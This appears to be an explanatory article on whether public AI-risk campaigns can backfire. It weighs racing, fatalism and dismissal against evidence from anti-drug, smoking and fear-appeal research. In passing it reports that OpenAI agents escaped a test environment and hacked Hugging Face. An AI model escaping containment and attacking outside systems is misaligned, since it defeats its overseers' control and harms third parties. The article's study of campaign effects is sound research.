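# Can public awareness campaigns about AI risk backfire?

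## What would count as a backfire?

Public awareness campaigns about AI risk are organised attempts to convince people that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and usually to get them to act. Most warn of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The campaigners include nonprofit groups, authors, politicians, and current and former employees of the companies building the technology.

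A campaign backfires when it moves an outcome in the direction opposite to its goal, compared with what would have happened without it. Some observers fear that warnings about AI risk have this effect. A government told that AI will become powerful may speed up development to get ahead of its rivals (racing). Listeners may conclude that nothing can be done (fatalism), or they may reject the warning as false, exaggerated or self-serving (dismissal). Whether any of these responses counts as a backfire depends on the campaign's goal, and the goals of AI risk campaigns differ more than their language suggests.

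### Five warnings and what they ask for

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They did not call for a law or a halt to AI development. Their aim, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion". By that standard, almost any amount of public argument about extinction was a success.

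Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked for far more in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that concentrated on technical research until about 2022 and then turned to raising the alarm, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). They want readers to believe that everyone will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They also want readers to press for an international treaty that bans it. A page on the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, invites readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge.

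ControlAI, the nonprofit behind *Superintelligent AI*, also wants a ban. It informs the public, helps people write to their representatives and briefs politicians, but it asks different audiences for different things. Its *Campaign Statement*, which British lawmakers sign, calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and does not mention a ban. A bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 does include one. Bills of that type very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

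On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in a public post that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". One resignation is barely a campaign, but Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that it drew over 150 million views within two days. Coxon mainly asked other laboratory researchers to consider calling for different conditions. In a TIME interview, republished by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he also demanded that the companies at least agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful AI to speed up the building of its successors. He gave ordinary readers nothing to do, and Forlini complains that they come away anxious and no wiser about how to act.

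MIRI aimed its next campaign, launched in November 2026, at those readers. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents AI companies' conduct as terms and conditions the public never agreed to, and visitors can sign to refuse them. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI also plans to show the campaign's film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

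Because these goals differ, whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on the campaign. If the campaigns led to years of public argument but no new law, the 2023 signatories would have got what their preamble asked for, while ControlAI would have failed. Racing, fatalism and dismissal deserve particular attention because each would work against nearly all of the goals.

### From exposure to policy

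A message can fail at many points between being published and changing the law. *Public Communication Campaigns* (Rice and Atkin, 2009) includes psychologist William McGuire's list of 13 possible steps, which begins with exposure and attention and ends with people encouraging others to change. For AI risk, a shorter list is enough: people have to notice the warning, believe it, care enough to give it time despite their other worries, and act. Their action then has to influence somebody's decision.

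Influence over government and company decisions matters more in AI risk campaigns than in most health campaigns. Smokers can achieve an anti-smoking campaign's goal themselves by quitting, but convincing citizens that superintelligence is deadly changes nothing about superintelligence until a government or company behaves differently.

View counts cover only the noticing. The communication researcher Robert Hornik, whose lecture appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Communicating to Advance the Public's Health* (2015), warned that virality is "not equal to useful effects". For the later steps, ControlAI's work provides some unusually concrete figures. lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, report that the group has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in the UK. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which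 won the signatures of perhaps five to ten parliamentarians. That is at best one signature per thousand emails. Meetings did far better: roughly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign beforehand signed after a briefing. (Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.)

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that appealing to the public is worthwhile because elected politicians want to please their constituents, so public demand makes regulation more likely. PauseAI, another campaign group, describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support. On this theory, the public contributes mainly by giving politicians permission to act.

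A warning about AI risk can lead people to dismiss the danger instead of believing in it. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called Coxon's post "sanctimonious doomer posting". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that sceptics have also suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Such reactions count as a backfire only if the warning left people more dismissive than they would otherwise have been, so a sceptic who stays equally sceptical doesn't count.

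Fatalism can stop people who care about a risk from acting on it. Coxon described this among his former colleagues, many of whom saw serious risks in the industry's course but treated the race as inevitable and kept quiet. They were insiders, and nothing suggests that a public campaign made them fatalistic, but their example shows that someone can fully accept a warning and carry on as before.

Racing is the hardest of the three to spot because the listener notices, believes and cares, but then acts in the wrong direction. *Do not accept* lists this reasoning among the companies' terms: "we can't stop, because someone else might build it first". A survey that measured only whether people took AI seriously would count this listener as a success.

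### The world without the campaign

An invented example shows why the comparison in the definition matters. Campaigners post a leaflet about AI risk to a randomly chosen half of the households in a town. In March, 40% of people in each half say they worry about AI. In April, an AI system breaks into the local hospital's records, and the story stays in the news for weeks. In May, 50% of people in the leaflet households say they worry, compared with 55% in the other households. Worry rose by ten points among people who were sent the leaflet, but it probably would have risen more without it.

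The break-in alone would have raised worry by fifteen points. The leaflet lowered worry by five points, so the total rise after the campaign was only ten. Perhaps some readers found the leaflet overblown and discounted the news that followed.

The households without a leaflet are a control group. They were assigned at random not to see the message, so they show what would have happened without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual (here 50 − 55 = −5), which can have the opposite sign from the change over time (50 − 40 = +10). Worry might also fall after a campaign that worked, if it would have fallen further without the campaign.

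September 2026 looked much like that April. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Opposition to data centres had already become a majority view in February and March. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's nearly identical resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon made much the same argument in different circumstances. So if concern about AI rose that autumn, the rise alone cannot show how much Coxon's post contributed. It cannot even rule out that the post held concern back, though that seems unlikely.

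Campaigners' own tests can have the same gap. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether reading it had changed their concern. Seventy-nine percent said their concern had increased. But everyone read a warning, so there was no control group, and participants had to judge their own change. The answer options were also skewed, with three grades of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. The texts may well have worked, but a backfire would have been very hard to detect with this design.

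### Null effects, side effects and hidden harm

Researchers often call a backfire a "boomerang effect". *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* uses both terms for persuasion that pushes a person's opinion away from the persuader's. For AI campaigns, the definition also has to cover effects on actions and policies, since changing opinions is only a means of influencing those.

A campaign that makes no detectable difference has a null effect, which is a failure but not a backfire. The LessWrong critic rcc predicts something close to this for MIRI's new film, because it never explains why superintelligence would lead to extinction and so gives newcomers no reason to change their minds. The Washington march had 1,056 of the 100,000 pledges it needed in May 2026. The organisers set that threshold because they think a small march can send the wrong message, which means a low turnout could do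 harm rather than have no effect.

Campaigns can also cause harm that has little to do with their goal. In 2007 the communication researchers Cho and Salmon listed 11 kinds of unintended effect in health campaigns, which *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology* summarises. The boomerang is one of them. Others include confusion about the risk, needless apprehension, and desensitisation, where people stop responding to a message they have heard too often. If an AI campaign made people lose sleep but raised support for a treaty, the lost sleep would be a harmful side effect, not a backfire. Not everyone makes this distinction. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* uses "backfire" for small unwanted effects, such as lower confidence in spotting manipulation, of videos that helped overall. The distinction is also less clear over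 time, because a public that one campaign has desensitised may be harder for the next to persuade.

A campaign can also harm some people even when its average effect is good. Smokers who doubted their ability to quit became less intent on quitting after they saw pictorial warnings, according to *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers' Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings*. If most other smokers respond well, the average can hide this effect. An AI warning could similarly make people who already feel powerless less intent on acting.

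Claims about subgroups need care, however. One randomised school programme on diet produced an apparent boomerang effect in mothers' soft drink consumption. *Changes in adolescents' and parents' intakes of sugar-sweetened beverages, fruit and vegetables* suggests that the mothers may have resisted the programme because they felt it threatened their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance. They may also have begun to report their consumption more accurately, or the result may have been due to chance. Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that moved the wrong way by luck, so such findings carry most weight when researchers predicted them beforehand or have seen them more than once.

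### When a few listeners outweigh the rest

Opinion surveys count every listener equally, but some listeners have more influence over policy than others. Rice and Atkin separate the people whose behaviour a campaign hopes to change from the opinion leaders who pass its message on, for better or worse, and from the policymakers who set the rules. With AI, the people whose behaviour matters most are the heads of a handful of companies and the governments that could restrain them.

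A campaign could therefore persuade most of a country that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, while also convincing a president or three chief executives that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. If those few leaders speed up development by more than public pressure slows it down, the campaign has backfired on the outcome its organizers care about most, even though polls would show that it had persuaded the public.

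This is plausible. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, and their companies kept building AI. *Do not accept*, a source hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company promised in 2023 to pause development it could not make safe, then dropped the promise in 2026, saying that a pause made no sense while rivals raced ahead. Believing the warning evidently does not stop a company from competing. But this does not show that the warning made any of them compete harder, since they had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

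Powerful listeners can also respond as campaigners hope. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. According to Out-Law, a Sanders bill to ban superintelligence is unlikely to get far because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for the industry.

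## Have awareness campaigns increased the behaviour they opposed?

Some campaigns have increased the behaviour they opposed, but the most famous example is weaker evidence of this than its reputation suggests. The US government's anti-drug advertising of 1999 to 2004 had no detectable effect on most measures and showed signs of harm on a few. The strongest evidence of backfire comes from two more unusual interventions: prison visits for young offenders, and road signs that told drivers how many people had died that year.

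### A billion dollars of anti-drug advertising

Between 1998 and 2004 Congress gave the White House drug office about $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. The office aimed its adverts at people aged 9 to 18 and their parents, and from September 1999 it bought enough space for the average young person to encounter 2.5 adverts a week. Congress also wanted proof that the adverts worked, and the research firm Westat and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School received $42.7 million to evaluate them.

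Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, used a survey that ran from November 1999 to June 2004. Interviewers visited the same young people at home up to four times, about a year apart. The sample was 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. About 65% of those approached took part in the first round, and in each later round 86% to 93% of those still eligible agreed to another interview. Participants answered in private, on a laptop with headphones.

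*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) describes two measures of exposure. "General" exposure was how often teenagers remembered seeing or hearing anti-drug adverts of any kind, in any medium. "Specific" exposure was how often they remembered each of the campaign's own adverts, which were played to them on a laptop. From the fourth wave of interviews, the researchers sometimes included an advert that had never aired, to identify teenagers who claimed to remember every advert they were shown.

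The campaign ran nationwide, so there was no control group. The researchers instead compared teenagers who remembered many adverts with teenagers who remembered few, but those groups could differ in other ways. To adjust for this, they used family background, school performance, television habits, friends' drug use and many other factors to estimate how likely each teenager was to have high exposure, then compared teenagers with similar estimates. This method, called propensity scoring, corrects only for differences the researchers measured. They also compared exposure in one round with answers in the next, because later opinions can't cause earlier viewing.

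The share of teenagers who recalled seeing the campaign's television adverts at least weekly doubled from 37% to 74%, and teenagers generally liked the adverts. But those with higher exposure did not later hold stronger anti-drug attitudes or feel more confident about refusing marijuana. Among 1,367 teenagers who had used marijuana in the past year, higher exposure did not predict quitting or cutting down. Parents who saw more adverts talked to their children more about drugs, but with no clear benefit to the children.

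Other results ran against the campaign's aim. Among teenagers who had never used marijuana, 82% of those with the least general exposure said in the next survey round that they would definitely not use it in the coming year, compared with 78% of those with the most. Orwin and colleagues summarise the relationship with a coefficient called gamma, which runs from −1 to +1. Here it was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.01. Among all pairs of teenagers who differ in both exposure and intention, gamma is the share in which the more exposed one has the firmer intention not to use marijuana, minus the share in which the less exposed one does. A value of −0.07 means that the more exposed teenager had the firmer intention in 46.5% of these pairs and the less exposed one in 53.5%, which is not far from an even split.

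That −0.07 is an average across the whole survey, and nearly all of it comes from the start. Gamma was −0.16 between the first and second rounds and stayed close to zero after that. The negative effect also appears only for general exposure, which includes other organisations' adverts. For the campaign's own adverts, the figure was −0.02, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Teenagers who recalled more of the campaign's own adverts later reported weaker disapproval of marijuana among parents and friends (−0.05), and more of them thought other young people used it. Over the whole period, they were no more likely to start using it themselves. However, greater exposure in the first half of 2003 predicted more new users a year later (+0.20, interval 0.04 to 0.35). Orwin and colleagues were wary of this result because the least exposed group had taken up marijuana at a suspiciously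 low rate. Still, this possible harm appeared after the drug office had switched in October 2002 to harder-hitting adverts about the consequences of marijuana, partly in response to hints of harm in earlier reports.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for these results. Of the 60 estimates in the evaluation's summary of delayed effects, ten are statistically significant, and all ten are unfavourable. Chance would be expected to produce about three significant estimates, roughly half of them favourable. Many of the estimates overlap, however, so the count exaggerates the evidence. A more serious worry than chance is that teenagers who were already curious about marijuana may have paid more attention to adverts about it, and that the adjustment did not fully account for this.

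### How a warning can make drug use look normal

Orwin and colleagues suspect that the adverts carried an unintended "meta-message". An advert that teaches teenagers to refuse marijuana implies that people will offer it to them. Someone who sees such adverts several times a week may conclude that most teenagers use the drug, and that this is normal. The campaign had planned to counter this by telling teenagers that most of their peers did not use drugs, but it broadcast very few adverts with that message.

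Two links in this chain appear in the data. Teenagers who recalled more adverts were more likely to think their peers used marijuana. And 21% of those who thought at least some of their peers used it regularly had started using it themselves a year later, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did. That gap could exist without any adverts, because some teenagers who think their friends use marijuana are right, and those friends can supply it.

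A small experiment did not rely on people remembering which adverts they had seen. Researchers randomly assigned first-year college students to watch science programmes with either anti-marijuana or anti-tobacco adverts in the breaks. Reason's *Your Tax Dollars at Work* reports that the students who saw the anti-marijuana adverts were less negative about marijuana afterwards. This supports the idea that such adverts can make attitudes to the drug more favourable, at least for an hour or so in a laboratory. It does not show that perceived popularity was the reason, or that anybody smoked more.

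### The audit, the reanalysis and the new slogan

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evaluation and found it credible. GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until the drug office could show that it worked. The auditors mainly criticised the campaign's lack of benefit, and described its harmful effects on whether people started using marijuana as limited. The drug office objected that the study was poorly suited to measuring impact and that the campaign had since changed. GAO replied that earlier overhauls, made during the survey, had not improved the results either.

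Scheier and Grenard (2010) drew a milder conclusion from the same survey in *Influence of a Nationwide Social Marketing Campaign on Adolescent Drug Use*. They tracked how each young person's drug use and memory of the campaign changed with age. From 12 to 14, both rose together. From 15 to 18, binge drinking and cigarette smoking declined as awareness grew. They found nothing significant for marijuana, though the estimates favoured the campaign. The pattern in the younger group is weak evidence of harm, since many things increase together at that age. But if using a different, reasonable statistical model changes the conclusion about a campaign, its effect was probably small in either direction.

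The drug office later rebranded the campaign as "Above the Influence", with adverts that appealed to teenagers' ambitions and independence. The communication researcher Michael Slater was testing a local programme with a similar theme, but up to 79% of the students in his study had seen the national adverts, which he told Medical Xpress (2011) "swamped" the local ones. This time, exposure to the national adverts predicted less marijuana use. Scheier, Grenard and Holtz (2011) interviewed young people at shopping malls and found that those who knew the new campaign held stronger anti-drug beliefs, although a one-off survey cannot show whether the awareness or the beliefs came first.

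These studies also rely on memory, and teenagers who avoid drugs may remember anti-drug adverts better. Slater's team had a good reply, reproduced in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*. They said it was unclear why that bias would make the new adverts look effective when it had not done so for the old ones. Most likely, the wording of the old adverts was at fault, and anti-drug advertising does not inherently backfire.

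### Smoking campaigns, good and bad

Two American campaigns against teenage smoking overlapped around 2000. "Think. Don't Smoke", which the tobacco industry paid for, showed wholesome teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke. "Truth" showed rebellious teenagers exposing how cigarette companies market their products and obscure the harm. For *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (2009), Davis, Farrelly and colleagues surveyed 34,740 students in seven communities from 2000 to 2002. Of these students, 16,327 completed all three waves of the survey.

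The table compares students who often remembered seeing a campaign with those who rarely or never did. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely in the first group. Each row includes only students who did not have the intention or habit at the start.

| Outcome by the final survey | "Truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to smoke soon | 0.48 | 1.76 |
| Intends to smoke within a year | No significant difference | No significant difference |
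| Expects to smoke in five years | 0.62 | No significant difference |
| Would accept a friend's cigarette | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Has no firm decision against smoking | 0.78 | No significant difference |
| Has smoked in the past month | 0.75 | No significant difference |
| Smokes on most days | 0.73 | No significant difference |

In these data, the "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign raised one of five measures of intention to smoke and neither measure of actual smoking, despite its reputation for making teenagers smoke. Students at low risk of smoking who often remembered the campaign became somewhat more disapproving of smoking, while students at higher risk barely responded.

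Whether the campaign failed depends on what its sponsors wanted. Davis and colleagues mention earlier suspicions that tobacco companies chose messages that would have little effect on the teenagers most likely to smoke. If those suspicions are correct, the sponsors intended the campaign to have no effect.

The evidence for "truth" also has a weakness. The survey began as an experiment in which two communities received extra "truth" advertising. The extra adverts barely changed how many students said they knew the campaign, and the researchers found no significant differences in smoking between communities. They instead compared individuals by what they remembered. One of the four researchers also worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth".

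The Food and Drug Administration's campaign "The Real Cost", launched in February 2014, is a more recent success. Its adverts focused on what cigarettes do to teenagers' looks, on addiction as a loss of control, and on the toxic chemicals in smoke. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (*Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, 2017) followed 5,185 young people who had never smoked, interviewing them before or soon after the launch, then up to three more times by March 2016. Those with high exposure had 30% lower odds of trying a cigarette (odds ratio 0.70, interval 0.55 to 0.91). The researchers estimate from this that the campaign kept about 350,000 young Americans from starting.

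Teenagers counted as having "high" exposure even if they had seen only one advert "very often". Some of the researchers worked for the FDA, which was therefore helping to evaluate its own campaign. But they also checked whether exposure predicted less marijuana use, as it should have if cautious teenagers both remember health adverts and avoid risks. It did not, which makes it more likely that the adverts themselves were responsible.

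The evidence for this success and the evidence of harm from the anti-drug campaign both rest on what teenagers remembered, so anyone who discounts one for that reason should discount the other too. Taken at face value, the two studies show that government advertising about the consequences of a drug can either discourage or encourage its use.

### Harm under stronger designs

In "Scared Straight" programmes, young offenders and children thought likely to offend visit a prison, where inmates tell them, often aggressively, what life inside is like. *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American trials with control groups, from 1967 to 1992, with nearly 1,000 participants in total. In the seven trials whose data on later offending could be pooled, the odds of offending were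 68% higher among those who had visited (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of the control group went on to offend, about 42% of the visitors would.

The trials were small and old, some had flaws in how they assigned people to groups, and they do not show why the visits did harm. Still, an average harmful effect across several separate trials is far better evidence than one survey of who remembers which advert, so Scared Straight is the clearest backfire of these cases.

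Many American states display the year's traffic deaths on electronic highway signs to encourage careful driving. Texas did so only in the week before each monthly meeting of its transportation commission (Hall and Madsen, 2022, *The Darkside of Nudges*). The meeting schedule has nothing to do with how dangerous the roads are, so it divided weeks into those with and without the message almost at random. Comparing them would mislead only if the weeks with the message were more dangerous for some other reason.

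In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient* (2022), Hall and Madsen report that crashes rose in weeks when road signs were meant to show a count of traffic deaths. The increase was 1.52% on the 5 kilometres of road after a sign and 1.35% over 10 kilometres. After adjusting for signs that didn't show the count throughout those weeks, they estimate that displaying it raised crashes over 10 kilometres by 4.5%, about as much as raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour.

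Hall and Madsen think the message distracted drivers when they needed to watch the road. They found that messages with higher death counts led to bigger increases in crashes. The message may have caused crashes because drivers took it seriously, rather than because they resented or disbelieved it.

### Surprising cases and missing ones

Writers on backfire return to these cases because they are surprising. Few people outside the field would have heard of them if the prison visits had changed nothing or the road signs had made drivers very slightly more careful. The famous cases therefore establish that awareness campaigns can increase what they oppose, but provide very little evidence of how often this happens.

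There is also a bias in the other direction, because campaigners often evaluate their own work and have little reason to look hard for harm. The anti-drug campaign got its large independent evaluation because Congress insisted on one. Few campaigners would have noticed an effect as small as the one in Texas. Drivers there passed the signs for years, and finding the effect took detailed records of signs and crashes. Some backfires have surely gone unrecorded. Even so, the successes above make it unreasonable to assume by default that a new campaign will do harm.

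### How much of this carries over to AI?

These campaigns all tried to change the behaviour of the people they warned, whereas most AI risk campaigns need citizens to put pressure on a government. An AI risk campaign would backfire in the equivalent way if it reduced support for regulation or made people keener to develop advanced AI before rivals do. None of these studies measured effects like these.

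The two cases with the best study designs are the least like an AI campaign. Scared Straight put a small number of troubled teenagers through an intense personal encounter, which has little in common with a film or a newspaper advert. The Texas signs distracted people while they were driving, when a lapse in attention can cause a crash, a danger that someone reading about AI at home doesn't face.

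The smoking campaigns are a closer comparison to AI risk campaigns. "Truth" attacked the conduct of an industry, much as MIRI's *Do not accept* does, and its record is mildly encouraging for that approach. "Think. Don't Smoke" is a reason to be suspicious when the companies selling a product also pay for the warnings about it. AI company heads who sign statements about extinction are in a similar position, but they said their own technology might be deadly, whereas tobacco companies told teenagers to make better choices.

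The anti-drug campaign is the closest match in form because it was a long, national mass-media campaign, and its suspected mechanism could plausibly operate in AI campaigns too. A campaign that keeps repeating that every company is racing may teach companies and officials that racing is normal. Ordinary citizens may come to see inaction as normal. When the organisers of the Washington march publish a pledge count far below their target, they also show each visitor that almost nobody has signed up. None of these studies tested whether that discourages political action, but a campaign could easily test this by showing the count to some visitors and hiding it from others.

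## When do frightening messages persuade, and when do people turn away?

Frightening messages usually persuade people a little, and they persuade more when they also say that the recommended action works. Psychologists have studied these messages since the early 1950s as "fear appeals", which describe a danger to move people towards a recommended action. Researchers still disagree about what happens when people recognise the danger but see no way to avoid it. An AI risk campaign can easily leave its audience in that position.

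### Two judgements in a row

In 1953, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming messages, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. People stopped paying attention, turned against the person delivering the message, or played down the danger. It remained unclear why some warnings got people to act while others provoked these reactions.

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an answer, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In her model, people who receive a warning make two judgements, one after the other.

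People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing. If they feel threatened, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they can take it (self-efficacy). When a message gives no information about either, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

People who think they can avert a danger try to control it. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of someone who learns about skin cancer and decides to wear sunscreen. People who think they can't avert the danger try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. The more threatened people feel, the more strongly they respond in either way.

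The table applies the model to four invented messages about AI.

| | The reader thinks action would work | The reader thinks nothing would work |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader feels threatened** | "Superintelligence could kill your family. Treaties have restrained dangerous weapons before, and politicians act on this when voters write to them." Prediction: the reader writes. | "Superintelligence will kill your family, and no government can stop the race to build it." Prediction: the reader avoids the subject, denies the danger or attacks the messenger. |
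| **The reader does not feel threatened** | "Chatbots sometimes get facts wrong. A short letter to your representative could fix this." Prediction: the reader agrees and does nothing. | "AI may cause some problems one day, and experts doubt that regulation would help." Prediction: the reader does nothing. |

The effect depends on the reader's judgement, whatever the writer intended. Someone who thinks politicians never listen could react to the first message as if it were the second.

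Witte adds that people switch from one response to the other at a "critical point", where the threat starts to outweigh efficacy. Someone with moderate faith in a remedy becomes more eager to use it as the danger looks worse, until the danger seems to overwhelm the remedy and they give up. A mild warning could therefore help while a stronger version of it does harm. This idea is hard to test because threat and efficacy have no common scale, so whenever a message fails, someone can say afterwards that it went past the critical point.

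Witte lists nuclear reactor accidents among the hazards that combine high threat with low efficacy, and an AI catastrophe would presumably be another. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radioactivity. Most people were asking about efficacy. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, presented the opposite problem. Tests were cheap and simple, but few Americans felt threatened enough to use one.

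### The average fear appeal

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues. It pooled the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none at all.

The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average effect size (d) of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. At 0.29, the average person who saw a frightening message was closer to its position than about 61% of the comparison group.

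The conversion formula in the researchers' paper turns an effect size of 0.29 into an odds ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the share of people who change from 30% to about 42%. One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, therefore overstated the effect when she told PsyPost in *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". She also said that the effect was small and that fear appeals were no panacea.

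Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without. The averages were also 0.43 for messages that recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. Frightening messages without an efficacy statement still persuaded people on average, although a strong version of Witte's theory predicts that they will backfire. Tannenbaum and her co-authors conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

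That conclusion is about averages, and the results of individual studies varied far more than chance would explain. In one experiment on HIV, a frightening message had an effect of 0.76 when it said condoms prevent infection and −0.19 when it said infection is possible even with a condom. Each figure came from only 30 people, so the true effect of the second message could easily be zero. A similar comparison with about 280 people per figure found effects of 0.81 and −0.01. In these two experiments, frightening people without offering a convincing remedy seems more likely to have had no effect than to have backfired.

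### Why six studies gave a different answer

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a much more sceptical conclusion from much less data in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They advised using threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

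Suppose a researcher gives half a class a frightening leaflet about flu and the other half a neutral one, then asks who intends to get vaccinated. Tannenbaum and her co-authors would include this study, but Peters and his co-authors would exclude it because the researcher didn't vary efficacy or check who got vaccinated.

There are good reasons for both of the stricter rules. People often fail to do what they say they intend to do. Leaflets that mention efficacy may also differ in other ways from leaflets that don't, so a comparison across studies can attribute to efficacy an effect that has another cause. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this second problem in their own analysis. But six studies can easily miss a small effect, so they are weak evidence that threat does nothing when efficacy is low.

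The two results conflict less than the argument between their supporters suggests. Both analyses found that fear works better with efficacy. For people who lack efficacy, one found a small benefit and the other found no detectable effect. Part of this difference may come from treating messages that don't mention efficacy as low-efficacy messages. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet with no advice in it already knows that quitting helps. Few people have similar knowledge about how to prevent an AI catastrophe, so AI campaigns may be closer to the conditions in which Peters and his co-authors found no detectable effect.

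### Saying that the action works

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people that counts only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. It separates messages that did not mention efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it, and it separates self-efficacy from response efficacy.

Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people they could take the action did not increase the effect (0.29 with, 0.31 without). Even discouraging messages did not clearly backfire. Their average effect was 0.23 when they cast doubt on the action and 0.09 when they called it difficult, though these figures come from only 17 and 10 comparisons.

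The finding on self-efficacy contradicts an earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which described self-efficacy as especially important. The disagreement is unresolved because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one article that varied self-efficacy information on its own. Their analysis is also not an independent check on the one from 2015, since Albarracín worked on both and the new search added just 15 comparisons.

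They also separately analyzed 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. Positive information, compared with negative or none, had an effect of 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. Both figures are more than twice the average effect of fear. A campaigner with a frightening message would probably gain more by making the remedy convincing than by making the danger sound worse.

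AI campaigns often stress how easy it is to act, for instance by offering a ready-made email to a member of parliament. Few people doubt that they can send an email, but more probably doubt that it will change anything. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, campaigns should address this second doubt. That is harder to do honestly, because emails from ControlAI's subscribers won very few parliamentarians' signatures. A campaign would do better to point to what its supporters have achieved together than to promise much from a single email.

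### Weaker results in recent studies

The pandemic led to many new experiments, with less encouraging results. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, 38 of which measured whether people intended to get vaccinated. Frightening messages significantly raised intentions in 18 of the 38 and had negligible or negative effects in another four.

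Some of the negative results are not backfires in the strict sense. In one study, Chinese students were less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after reading about the downsides of refusing it than after reading about the benefits of having it. This shows that the positive message worked better, but not that the frightening one was worse than saying nothing.

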